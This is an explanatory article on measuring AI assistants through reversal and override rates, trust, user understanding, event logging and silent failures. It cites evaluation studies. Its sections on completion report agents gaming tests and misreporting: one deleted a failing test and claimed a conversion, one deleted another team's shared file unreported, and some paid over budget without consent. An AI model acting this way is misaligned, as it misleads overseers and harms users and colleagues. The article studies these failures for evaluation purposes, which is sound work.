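# Measuring AI assistants beyond speed and completion: reversals, overrides, trust after errors and user understanding

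## What is being measured when people use an AI assistant

An AI assistant is software that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks for a person. An assistant that operates other software is called an agent, for instance one that sends an email, edits code or buys a ticket. Developers and buyers mostly judge assistants by how long a task takes and by the completion rate, which is the share of tasks recorded as finished.

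Four measures cover part of what speed and completion leave out. The reversal rate is the share of the assistant's executed actions that someone undoes within a stated period. The manual override rate is the share of its proposals or running actions that the user rejects, stops or replaces with their own decision. Trust recovery is how much of their lost trust or reliance users regain after an error, and how soon. User understanding is what users can correctly say, predict or do about the assistant's work and limits when tested. In 2026, designers including Victor Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, proposed versions of all four for agents. Yocco's proposals appear in *Beyond Generative* and its sequel, *Designing For Agentic AI*.

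### One errand, from request to aftermath

In Yocco's example, an assistant is looking after a traveller's trip when the airline cancels the 10:05 a.m. flight on the day of departure. The assistant detects the cancellation and shows a four-step plan: cancel the old booking and process the refund, book a confirmed seat on a non-stop flight at 2:30 p.m., tell the hotel to expect a late arrival, and email the new itinerary to the traveller and their human assistant. Three buttons under the plan let the traveller proceed, edit the plan, or choose "Handle it Myself".

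Time is harder to measure than it looks, because the result depends on when timing starts and ends. It can start at the cancellation, when the plan appears, or when the traveller clicks "Proceed". Starting at the click gives the most flattering figure because it leaves out the minutes the traveller spent reading. Timing can end when the airline confirms the ticket and the assistant's work is done, or it can include the traveller's remaining work, which may still involve half an hour of phone calls.

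Researchers can first observe an override when the plan appears on the screen. Clicking "Handle it Myself" clearly counts as one, and so does pressing a stop button after two of the four steps have run. Edits are harder to classify because a traveller who swaps the 2:30 flight for a later one has replaced one decision and accepted the other three.

Once the traveller approves, the software logs each step the assistant takes as a separate action. It also records completion at this stage, typically when the airline's system returns a confirmation. That record shows that a booking exists, but nothing in the booking system shows whether a 2:30 departure will get the traveller to that evening's dinner.

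Reversals happen after the assistant has acted. The traveller may press an "Undo" button, or may call the airline and change the flight by hand, in which case the assistant's log may not record the change. Anyone counting reversals must also choose an observation window, the period after an action during which an undo counts as a reversal. A traveller who notices the problem only at the airport will act hours after the booking. Some steps can't be undone; for example, nobody can recall the itinerary once the human assistant has read it.

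Logs mostly don't record trust or understanding, so evaluators have to ask users about them. Asking the same few questions before the trip, after a mistake and again some weeks later would show a fall in trust and any recovery. To test understanding, Yocco suggests hiding the plan and asking test participants to list its steps ten seconds later. Evaluators could also ask the traveller to say who received the itinerary, or what the assistant would have done if there had been no non-stop flight.

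### Four modes of autonomy

The errand above included an approval step. Many assistants skip this step, at least for some tasks, and this changes which measures can yield data. Yocco distinguishes four modes, adapted from the levels the engineering body SAE uses for self-driving cars.

| Mode | What the assistant does | In the flight errand | How the user disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and suggest | Flags a problem and takes no action | Alerts the traveller to the cancellation | Dismisses the alert |
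| Plan and propose | Works out a full plan and waits | Shows the four steps, with nothing booked | Rejects or replaces the plan |
| Act with confirmation | Prepares everything except the final step | Fills in the booking and drafts the emails, then waits for one click | Declines the final step |
| Act autonomously | Acts within limits the user set earlier | Rebooks, then sends a notice with an "Undo" button | Undoes the result |

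In the first three modes, the assistant shows the user something before anything takes effect, so disagreement naturally takes the form of a refusal, and the override rate is the measure to watch. In the autonomous mode, the user reviews a history of finished actions, as Yocco puts it, and usually objects to an action by reversing it. There are exceptions. A traveller can confirm a booking, regret it an hour later and cancel it, which is a reversal in the third mode, or can stop an autonomous assistant halfway through, which is an override in the fourth.

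This matters when comparing two versions of a product. Suppose 12 of every 100 travellers decline to confirm the flight in the confirmation mode, and the company then switches everyone to the autonomous mode. The override rate will fall to nearly zero even though the assistant chooses exactly the same flights. Some of the 12 will be counted as reversals, if they notice in time and think it worth the trouble, but the rest won't appear in either count.

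The modes are also settings for each type of task, not stages in an assistant's development. In Yocco's example, a user lets an agent act autonomously on scheduling but only make suggestions about financial transactions. The log therefore has to record the mode for each action, because a single override rate for the assistant would mix modes that should be measured separately.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. At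 the consultant level, users may be unable to take over directly and can only pause the agent or send it requests. An evaluator who counted only direct takeovers would then record an override rate of zero, whatever the users thought.

### Where speed and completion come from

Time and completion are much older than AI assistants. They come from usability testing, in which researchers watch people try to get something done with a product. The International Organization for Standardization set out the tradition's best-known definition in its standard 9241-11. In the first edition ISO (1998) already tied usability to how far users achieve their goals and what resources they expend on the way. The second edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), has three components:

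- Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals.
- Efficiency is the resources used in relation to the results achieved. Typical resources are time, human effort, costs and materials.
- Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

The two familiar measures, completion rate and time, cover only a small part of these definitions. A completion rate captures completeness but misses accuracy unless the test of "finished" is demanding. Time is only one of the four resources, and neither measure covers satisfaction. ISO also distinguishes a goal, which is an intended outcome, from a task, which is a set of activities undertaken to reach it. The traveller's goal is to arrive in time for dinner, and the task is to rebook a flight. Completion rates apply to tasks rather than goals.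 ISO defines harm from use separately, as negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, whether they affect the user or someone else.

Speed and completion are popular measures for good reasons. The usability firm MeasuringU calls completion the fundamental usability metric. An observer codes each attempt as 1 or 0, and both engineers and executives understand the result. By the firm's count, completion rates are used in about 86% of summative usability tests, which score a product, and 79% of formative ones, which look for problems during design. With an AI agent, both measures are even easier to collect, because the software already stores a start time, an end time and a confirmation, so nobody has to contact a user.

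Research on agents shows the same preference. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of how researchers test agents built on large language models, identifies task completion as the predominant measure of overall performance and lists latency (waiting time) and cost beside it. For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 papers on agent evaluation published between January 2023 and April 2025. Technical measures such as task success and latency appeared in 83% of the papers, human-centred measures such as trust and usability in 30%, and both kinds in only 15%. Only 5% measured anything over time, which is necessary for studying trust recovery. The reviewers attribute this pattern to a bias toward measures that are easy to automate, repeat and rank on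 a leaderboard. They acknowledge that their sample may not reflect what companies measure privately. It also ends well before the agents of late 2026.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers have to measure trust and reliance separately, although people use the words in much the same way in everyday speech. Trust is the user's belief or feeling that the assistant can be relied on, while reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the assistant's output or delegating a task without checking.

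Research on autopilots and industrial control established the distinction between trust and reliance long before chatbots. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. The review gives the example of an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but does not have enough time to engage it.

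People can rely on an AI assistant without trusting it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Surveys hint that reliance on AI is fairly common, though much depends on how the question is worded. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of programmers who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. In the survey itself, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), only 7% of the 14,304 people who answered the question on trust said they trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions. Stack Overflow also reports that 87% have some level of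 trust, but this includes the 48% who trust the output when they can easily verify it, and someone who accepts an answer only after checking it is arguably relying on the check rather than on the AI.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The 12-item scale *Trust in Automation* has a three-item short form. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, notes that answers to the short form predicted people's intention to rely on a system. In Lee and See's chain, intention comes one step before behaviour, so researchers who want to measure reliance have to look at what users accepted, rejected or left unchecked.

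Even a full record of when a user relied on an assistant does not show whether that reliance was appropriate. Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts the assistant's output where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. A traveller over-relies by approving a suggested flight that lands too late, and under-relies by turning down the best available flight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that trust scores are not informative about whether reliance is appropriate.

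### Reading a rate

Completion, override and reversal rates all divide the number of times an event happened by the number of times it could have happened. Most of the confusion about these rates comes from the choice of denominator.

Suppose the assistant shows 200 rebooking plans and 30 travellers choose to handle things themselves. The override rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The other 170 plans go ahead with four actions each, for a total of 680 actions, and 17 travellers later undo one action each. The reversal rate is 17 out of 680 (2.5%) per action, or 17 out of 170 (10%) per errand. Both figures are correct, so readers can't tell which one "reversal rate" refers to without the denominator. This reference counts reversals per executed action unless it states otherwise.

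A rate from a sample is an estimate of the rate over very many cases, and a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that long-run rate. At the usual 95% level, if someone repeated the study many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. MeasuringU recommends the adjusted Wald interval, which works well in small samples because it in effect adds two successes and two failures to the data. If one user in five completes a task, the observed rate is 20% and the interval runs from 2% to 64%. The interval narrows to roughly 13% to 29% with 20 out of 100, and to roughly 18% to 23% with 200 out of 1,000.

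The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand actions by ten users are not independent, because one cautious person may account for most of the undos, so the interval should be wider than the formula suggests. A larger sample also doesn't correct for events missing from the log. If half the travellers who changed their flight did it by telephone, an estimate from a million bookings would be precise but only about half the true rate of changes.

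## Why speed and completion rate are not enough

In the flight errand, the task counts as complete once the airline confirms the booking, even if the flight is unsuitable. Completion tests for other kinds of work have similar gaps, and speed measurements can leave out the time people spend checking or repairing the result.

### Finished work that people would not accept

The clearest evidence comes from programming, because software projects check in two ways whether work is finished. First, automatic tests run the new code and check its results. Then a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, scores AI agents only on the automatic tests.

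METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests of AI-written code with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Since maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

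Maintainers rejected some changes for their style and others because they broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem. A looser standard made little difference. When METR counted every change that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models still scored about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and the figure of one half may well be out of date. Any team that has both an automatic score and a human decision on the same piece of work can easily repeat the comparison.

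Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them.

The agent's own report is a weaker test of completion. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to search real programming sessions for agents that overstated their success. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. In one public session, the agent deleted a test that kept failing, then announced that it had converted the set of tests to a new format. An evaluator who relied on that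 message would have recorded the task as complete.

### Finished in a way the user never agreed to

An assistant can also get the right result in a way the user would have refused. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) scored completion and violations on the same runs. They all work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, the main assistant they tested.

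The assistants ran errands in a simulated world of restaurants, shops, clinics and airlines, each with its own website, inbox and phone line. A language model played the user. It answered questions based on a preset intention but never volunteered information, so the assistant had to ask.

Some tasks contain a trap. In one kind, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft message they have not approved. The assistant should ask before sending it, and the simulated user then says no. Each trap has a matched control that differs only in the detail that makes it right to act. In the control for this trap, the user says yes and the assistant must send the message. An assistant that never sent anything would pass every trap of this kind but fail the controls.

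The Wajo researchers gave each assistant 104 errands to measure completion, 60 trap tasks and 147 controls, and each assistant attempted every task three times. Grading started from the final state of the simulated businesses and mailboxes, then used the log of the assistant's steps. The researchers call the share of trap runs without a violation the "trust rate", but the table below calls it "no violation" because it describes what the assistant did, not what any user believed.

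| System | Errands completed | Trap runs: no violation | Trap runs: goal met | Trap runs: goal met with no violation | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 65% | 50% | 92% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 77% | 48% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 73% | 56% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 82% | 66% | 94% |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 87% | 81% | 93% |
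| Fo | 71% | 94% | 88% | 85% | 91% |

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant. The next three rows are language models given the same tools as Fo and a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. Fo's guardrails are checks that can hold back a message or payment.

GLM 5.3 Flash met the goal slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the trap tasks, 77% to 73%. But GPT-5.6 Sol more often met it without a violation, 56% to 48%. More than a third of GLM's apparent successes involved something the user had not agreed to. On ordinary shopping errands, too, a model given only the basic instruction would pay when shipping costs pushed the total over the budget, and tell the user afterwards.

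Fo's guardrails barely change its completion rate, which is 70% without them and 71% with them. The no-violation rate rises by six percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from just below zero to 14 points, so chance could explain the difference. A timing measure would probably count against Fo, because its simulated user had to reply 0.82 times per trap run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the three models with basic instructions. Each reply takes some of the user's time but also gives the user a chance to say no.

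Fo's lead needs independent confirmation, since its makers also wrote the traps and the grading rules. OpenClaw had fewer tools, which explains part of its low completion rate. The researchers read every violation the AI graders flagged. For the three basic models, they judged only about half to be clear harms, and the rest included debatable cases and grading errors. They have not yet compared the AI graders with human raters. The simulated user got 11% of its decisions wrong, though the researchers excluded runs where this changed a grade. The traps are designed to tempt the assistant, so the percentages do not estimate how often violations happen in daily use. The gap between "goal met" and "goal met with no violation" is the more useful finding, because it appears for every system, including Wajo's own.

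Agents can also cheat by passing a completion test without properly doing the work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds Gray Swan's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

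In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of software components that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A completion test that checked only the free space would have passed this run.

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

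Agents may cheat more when they know which test they have to pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that the average pass rate on a cybersecurity benchmark fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were excluded. A company that shows its agents the completion test should therefore expect some of the completion rate to come from cheating, and should have people read a sample of the finished work.

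### Time misjudged, and time passed to other people

From February to June 2025, METR ran an experiment on how AI affects working time. It recruited 16 experienced programmers from major open-source projects, who brought 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly for the easier tasks, which would have made the tool look faster than it is.

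Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after doing the work, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The slowdown result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers working on code they knew well. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newcomers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considers these data unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and some participants held back tasks for the same reason.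 The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI, which would make the estimated speedup too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part.

The researchers also had trouble timing tasks because some programmers ran several agents at once, a problem anyone timing agents will face. If a programmer supervises three agents for an hour and each finishes one task, each task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the programmer's attention on average. Either figure can be right for some purpose, but two products can't be fairly compared if one is measured by clock time and the other by the programmer's attention.

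METR's next study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models and had no group working without AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and its design gives no estimate of the gain over working without AI. However, it avoids a common fault in timing studies by comparing the time needed to reach the same quality.

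Preliminary findings by METR, described in Anthropic (2026), also suggest that newer models save users considerably more time than older ones. METR analyzed conversations with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, from April and May 2026, using Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI. Guesses of this kind correlated with known times from an earlier study. Programmers probably save time with the tools of late 2026, but it is still hard to establish how much by asking them.

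In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. By respondents' own estimates, much of the extra speed did not become extra value. METR doubts the size of even these figures. Its staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they had the 2025 trial in mind.

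An assistant can also save its user time without saving the organisation any, because it can create extra work for colleagues. Suppose an employee takes 60 minutes to write a report and a colleague takes 20 minutes to review it. With an assistant, the employee finishes in 25 minutes, but the colleague needs 45 minutes to trace unsupported figures and repair the text. The employee saves 35 minutes, but the two of them together save only 10 (80 minutes before, 70 now). If two colleagues each have to do the review, the total rises from 100 minutes to 115. A fair comparison adds up the time everyone spends doing, checking and repairing the work, with and without the assistant.

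The earlier studies contain examples of extra work for other people. METR's maintainers spent time reading even the AI-written changes they rejected. The team whose file disappeared from the shared cache would have had to rebuild it. In the Wajo evaluation, Fo's privacy guardrail sometimes removed details that the user had asked Fo to share, such as travel dates or a property address. This did not change any grades, but the recipient sometimes lacked information they needed and would presumably have had to write back for it.

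Longer sessions can produce better results. In a project that Anthropic describes, Stanford researchers studying conversations with Claude found that friction was common and often productive, because users who went back and forth clarified what they wanted and got better results. A user can also shorten a session by not reading the output, which may raise the completion rate but leave the user understanding less of the work.

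### Waiting that feels shorter

The programmers of 2025 misjudged how long hours of work took. People's sense of a short wait also depends on more than its length. Kirmayr and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 45 participants, presented in 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Participants made multi-step requests to an in-car voice assistant while attending to a second task, as a driver would. The assistant announced its planned steps and intermediate results in some conditions, and stayed silent until it had the final answer in another.

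Participants rated the assistant as faster when it gave updates, and they reported more trust, a better experience and a lower workload. Updates can therefore make an assistant seem faster without speeding up the underlying work, while users may hardly notice if a silent assistant becomes somewhat faster. In interviews, participants said they would like detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable.

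Perceived speed is worth measuring as well as clock time, because a driver who hears nothing may wonder whether the assistant is still working. In ISO's definition of usability, perceived speed belongs under satisfaction and clock time under efficiency. To support a claim that an assistant saves labour, researchers need to measure clock time, which a questionnaire item such as "the assistant was fast" cannot replace.

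### What speed and completion are still good for

The 2025 trial also shows why it is useful to measure time. If METR had only interviewed its programmers, it would have concluded that AI saved them a fifth of their time. Trust and satisfaction ratings have the same weakness as those estimates, because they depend on what people notice and remember. The user's mood doesn't change measured times or pass-or-fail results, so an evaluator can use them to compare versions of a product on identical tasks.

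Completion rate often tracks value, though imperfectly. METR maintains that benchmarks are informative and useful for comparing models, even though their scores overstate how much of the work people would accept. In the Wajo results, the systems that completed more errands mostly committed fewer violations. OpenClaw is the exception, with the lowest completion rate but the fourth-lowest violation rate of the six systems. Six systems are too few to establish a rule, particularly when two are versions of the same product, but these results don't suggest that finishing more errands generally requires more violations.

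Evaluators can also keep the completion rate but set a stricter test for what counts as complete. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this for the public code of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. It counted only changes that the project had merged, and asked three AI models how long each would have taken an experienced engineer working alone without AI. On a small but growing share of the days a contributor worked, that person's merged changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The hours are AI models' estimates and a merged change may still contain faults, but merging at least shows that the project accepted the work.

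Completion rates are most reliable as evidence of a problem. OpenClaw completed 42% of its errands, so it left most of them to the user, however well it behaved otherwise. Only 22% of the errands succeeded in all three attempts, which matters to someone who wants to delegate the same chore every week. A high completion rate is harder to interpret because it may include poor results, violations and cheating, as well as failures that users never signal.

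Speed and completion rate are suitable for comparing two versions of an assistant on the same tasks, in the same autonomy mode and with the same definition of "finished". For a fair comparison, the timing has to run until the work reaches a stated quality and include the time people spend checking and repairing it. If the newer version then completes more tasks in less time with no increase in violations, it is probably better for those tasks. Whether to let it act without confirmation is a separate decision that also requires evidence about what users undo, refuse and understand.

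## What to record, and why silence is not approval

An ordinary activity log stores what the assistant did. To measure reversals and overrides, a team also needs a record of what the user saw, what they did in response, and which action each response was about. The software has to record this at the time, because the team can't reconstruct it later.

### Building the event log

The software writes one row per action and fills in the fields in this order:

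1. Give every action a permanent identifier. Yocco would assign one to each distinct thing an agent does, including proposals. Store the user, errand and session identifiers beside it, because they are hard to reconstruct later. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had no reliable way to group requests from customers' own agents into sessions, so they had to analyse each action in isolation.
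2. Record the type of action and the autonomy mode. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, include names for a few broad operations, such as "execute_tool" when an agent runs a tool. That name covers a payment and a calendar entry alike, so a team also needs its own list of types.
3. Rate the stakes and the reversibility before anyone knows how the action turned out. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, offer a usable scale. It combines how hard the outcome is to undo, who sees it and how much damage a mistake would do, and it has four levels: ephemeral, operational, consequential and high-stakes. Reversibility needs a field of its own as well, because an action that nobody can undo will always look untouched.
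4. Record what the user was able to see and when. A notification that reached the phone is different from one the user opened.
5. Record what the user did next: approved, edited, rejected, stopped, undid, or nothing. "No response recorded" should be a separate value, never a blank that someone later reads as consent.
6. Link later changes to the original action. An "Undo" button can pass the identifier along automatically. To find changes made elsewhere, the software has to check back, for instance by comparing the airline's current booking with the one the assistant made. The row should also name who made the change, since an agent that corrects itself has not been overruled by its user.

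For the flight errand, the log might look like this:

| ID | Time | Event | Stakes | Can anyone undo it? | What the traveller saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7:42 | Assistant proposes the four-step plan | – | Nothing to undo yet | Full plan, on screen for 7 minutes | Traveller clicked "Proceed" |
| A1 | 7:49 | Assistant cancels the old booking and requests a refund | Consequential | No | Step in the plan | No response recorded |
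| A2 | 7:49 | Assistant books the 2:30 p.m. flight | Consequential | Yes, for a fee | Step in the plan | Changed by E1 |
| A3 | 7:50 | Assistant tells the hotel to expect a late arrival | Consequential | Only by a second message | Step in the plan, without the message text | No response recorded |
| A4 | 7:50 | Assistant emails the itinerary to the traveller and their human assistant | Operational | No | Email delivered, not opened | Replaced by E2 |
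| E1 | 9:20 | Traveller phones the airline and moves to a 12:50 p.m. flight | – | – | – | Changes A2 |
| E2 | 9:31 | Traveller emails the new itinerary to the human assistant | – | – | – | Replaces A4, because of E1 |

In this example, a seat on the 12:50 opened up only after the assistant had booked the 2:30, so the booking was reasonable at the time. The software detected the phone call by checking the airline's record that evening. If the team had relied on the "Undo" button alone, all four actions would have looked untouched. The note "because of E1" keeps an analyst from counting two separate objections when the traveller changed their mind only once.

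### Actions, errands, sessions and users

The same log can yield a rate per action, per errand, per session or per user. A rate per action measures how much of the assistant's work people undo, while a rate per errand measures how often a customer has to fix something. Sessions, which are continuous periods of use, suit chat better than errands. If a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, the 7:49 booking and the 9:20 phone call fall into different sessions, and an analyst who looks for reversals only within a session will miss this reversal.

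Pooling everyone's actions gives the most active users the most weight. Suppose nine people each have an assistant carry out 20 actions and undo one, a rate of 5%. A tenth person runs 820 actions and undoes 164 of them, or 20%. The pooled rate is 173 out of 1,000, or 17.3%, while the average of the ten personal rates is 6.5% and the median is 5%. A team estimating how much repair work to expect needs the pooled rate, but telling a new customer that people typically undo a sixth of what the assistant does would mislead them. A report can give both the pooled and per-person rates, along with the busiest user's share of actions, in one extra line.

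Anthropic's study had this problem on a large scale. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool by an agent, and warns that the sample over-represents work involving many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, but that doesn't mean half the customers or tasks were in software.

To allow for heavy users in the confidence interval, an analyst can resample people instead of actions. The analyst draws ten users at random from the ten, allowing repeats, keeps all the actions of each user drawn, and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand such samples, the middle 95% of the rates give an approximate interval. In the example it would be very wide, because about a third of the samples leave out the tenth user. Ten users are too few for a reliable interval, but its width at least indicates that the rate is very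 uncertain.

### Yocco's 24-hour rule

Most rows in a real log will end in "no response recorded", and someone has to decide how to count them. Yocco proposes counting them as successes for autonomous agents. If an agent acts at 9:00 a.m. and no human modifies or reverts the action by 9:00 the next morning, the system tags it "Accepted".

The rule has real attractions. It covers every action and never interrupts anyone. For something people look at daily and can change with one click, such as a calendar entry, a day of silence probably is weak evidence that the entry was fine. (Whether 24 hours is the right period is a separate matter, which belongs with the reversal rate.)

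But suppose that in action A3 in the log, the assistant wrote to the hotel chain's other branch in the same city. The traveller never saw the message, and the right hotel happened to keep the room anyway. At 7:50 the next morning, the system tags the message as accepted. It would give the same tag to an action the user disliked but found too tedious to reverse, and to one the user did not notice until the third day. A company could also raise its acceptance rate by making the "Undo" button harder to find.

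### Failures that users never mentioned

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often people stay silent when a chatbot fails them. Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for releasing their chats. They removed conversations that were adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, which left 196,704. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each conversation and tagged it with any of 28 labels that applied, including one for failing to do what the user had asked.

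The researchers then set aside 28,141 conversations that contained only an immediate refusal. The model had tagged 29,640 (18%) of the remaining 168,563 as failures. In 78% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

One user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answered Baltimore. When the user asked for Baltimore's number and then Chicago's, ChatGPT gave 348 homicides for Baltimore, most of them with guns, and 492 for Chicago. The user never pointed out the contradiction and just asked again which city had the most homicides. Someone who read only the user's messages would see a person happily asking follow-up questions, so continued use is no better a sign of approval than silence.

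The 78% figure is high partly because many conversations were short. In 63.5% of the sampled chats, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the share of silent failures fell to 54.7%. This lower figure is a fairer estimate of how often people keep quiet while they are still there to object. The 78% figure is closer to the share of failures that an acceptance rule would miss, since such a rule counts everyone who left as satisfied.

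Both figures depend on a model's judgement of what counts as a failure. Potts and Sudhof tuned the tagging against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand, then each read 100 more alongside Claude's notes, which may have swayed them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, later re-examined 1,044 of the failures and rated 95% of them confirmed or plausible, but nobody asked the users. In one conversation tagged as a failure, ChatGPT wrote generic directions for a teachers' meeting and exceeded a 75-word limit, but the user may have noticed and not minded.

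The conversations are also old, dating from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, and most were with GPT-4. Opus judged that 94% of the failures would probably persist with a more capable model, because so many came from the assistant guessing what an unclear request meant instead of asking. Potts and Sudhof did not test this prediction on newer conversations. Today's models surely fail less often at the same requests. But the share of remaining failures that users don't complain about could be just as high, because the failures they did complain about were more often due to a lack of ability, which better models fix first.

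People are also more likely to discover a mistake in a booking than in a chat answer. A traveller will eventually notice a ticket for the wrong day, but may never learn that a murder statistic was wrong. The 54.7% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many bad agent actions go unchallenged, but it is still strong evidence against tagging silence as acceptance without checking any of it.

Complaints come disproportionately from people who can spot mistakes. Visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users can run the code and see it fail. Two assistants with the same error rate could therefore have quite different reversal rates if one serves programmers and the other serves people asking about employment law.

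### Reading corrections in chat text

Where there is no undo button, an analyst has to infer objections from the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted negative feedback into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something missing. Human annotators agreed reasonably well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

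Software did much worse. Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It was a small model even then, and a current one would presumably do better. Before publishing a correction rate, a team should still measure both error rates on a few hundred messages that people have labelled.

Many follow-up messages aren't corrections. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, found that people who write with an assistant often use later messages to change what they want, explore the text or add new content. Corrections may also apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to identify feedback that would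 apply to anyone asking the same question, and it classified 48% of the feedback this way. As an example of feedback that applies only to one user, they describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan.

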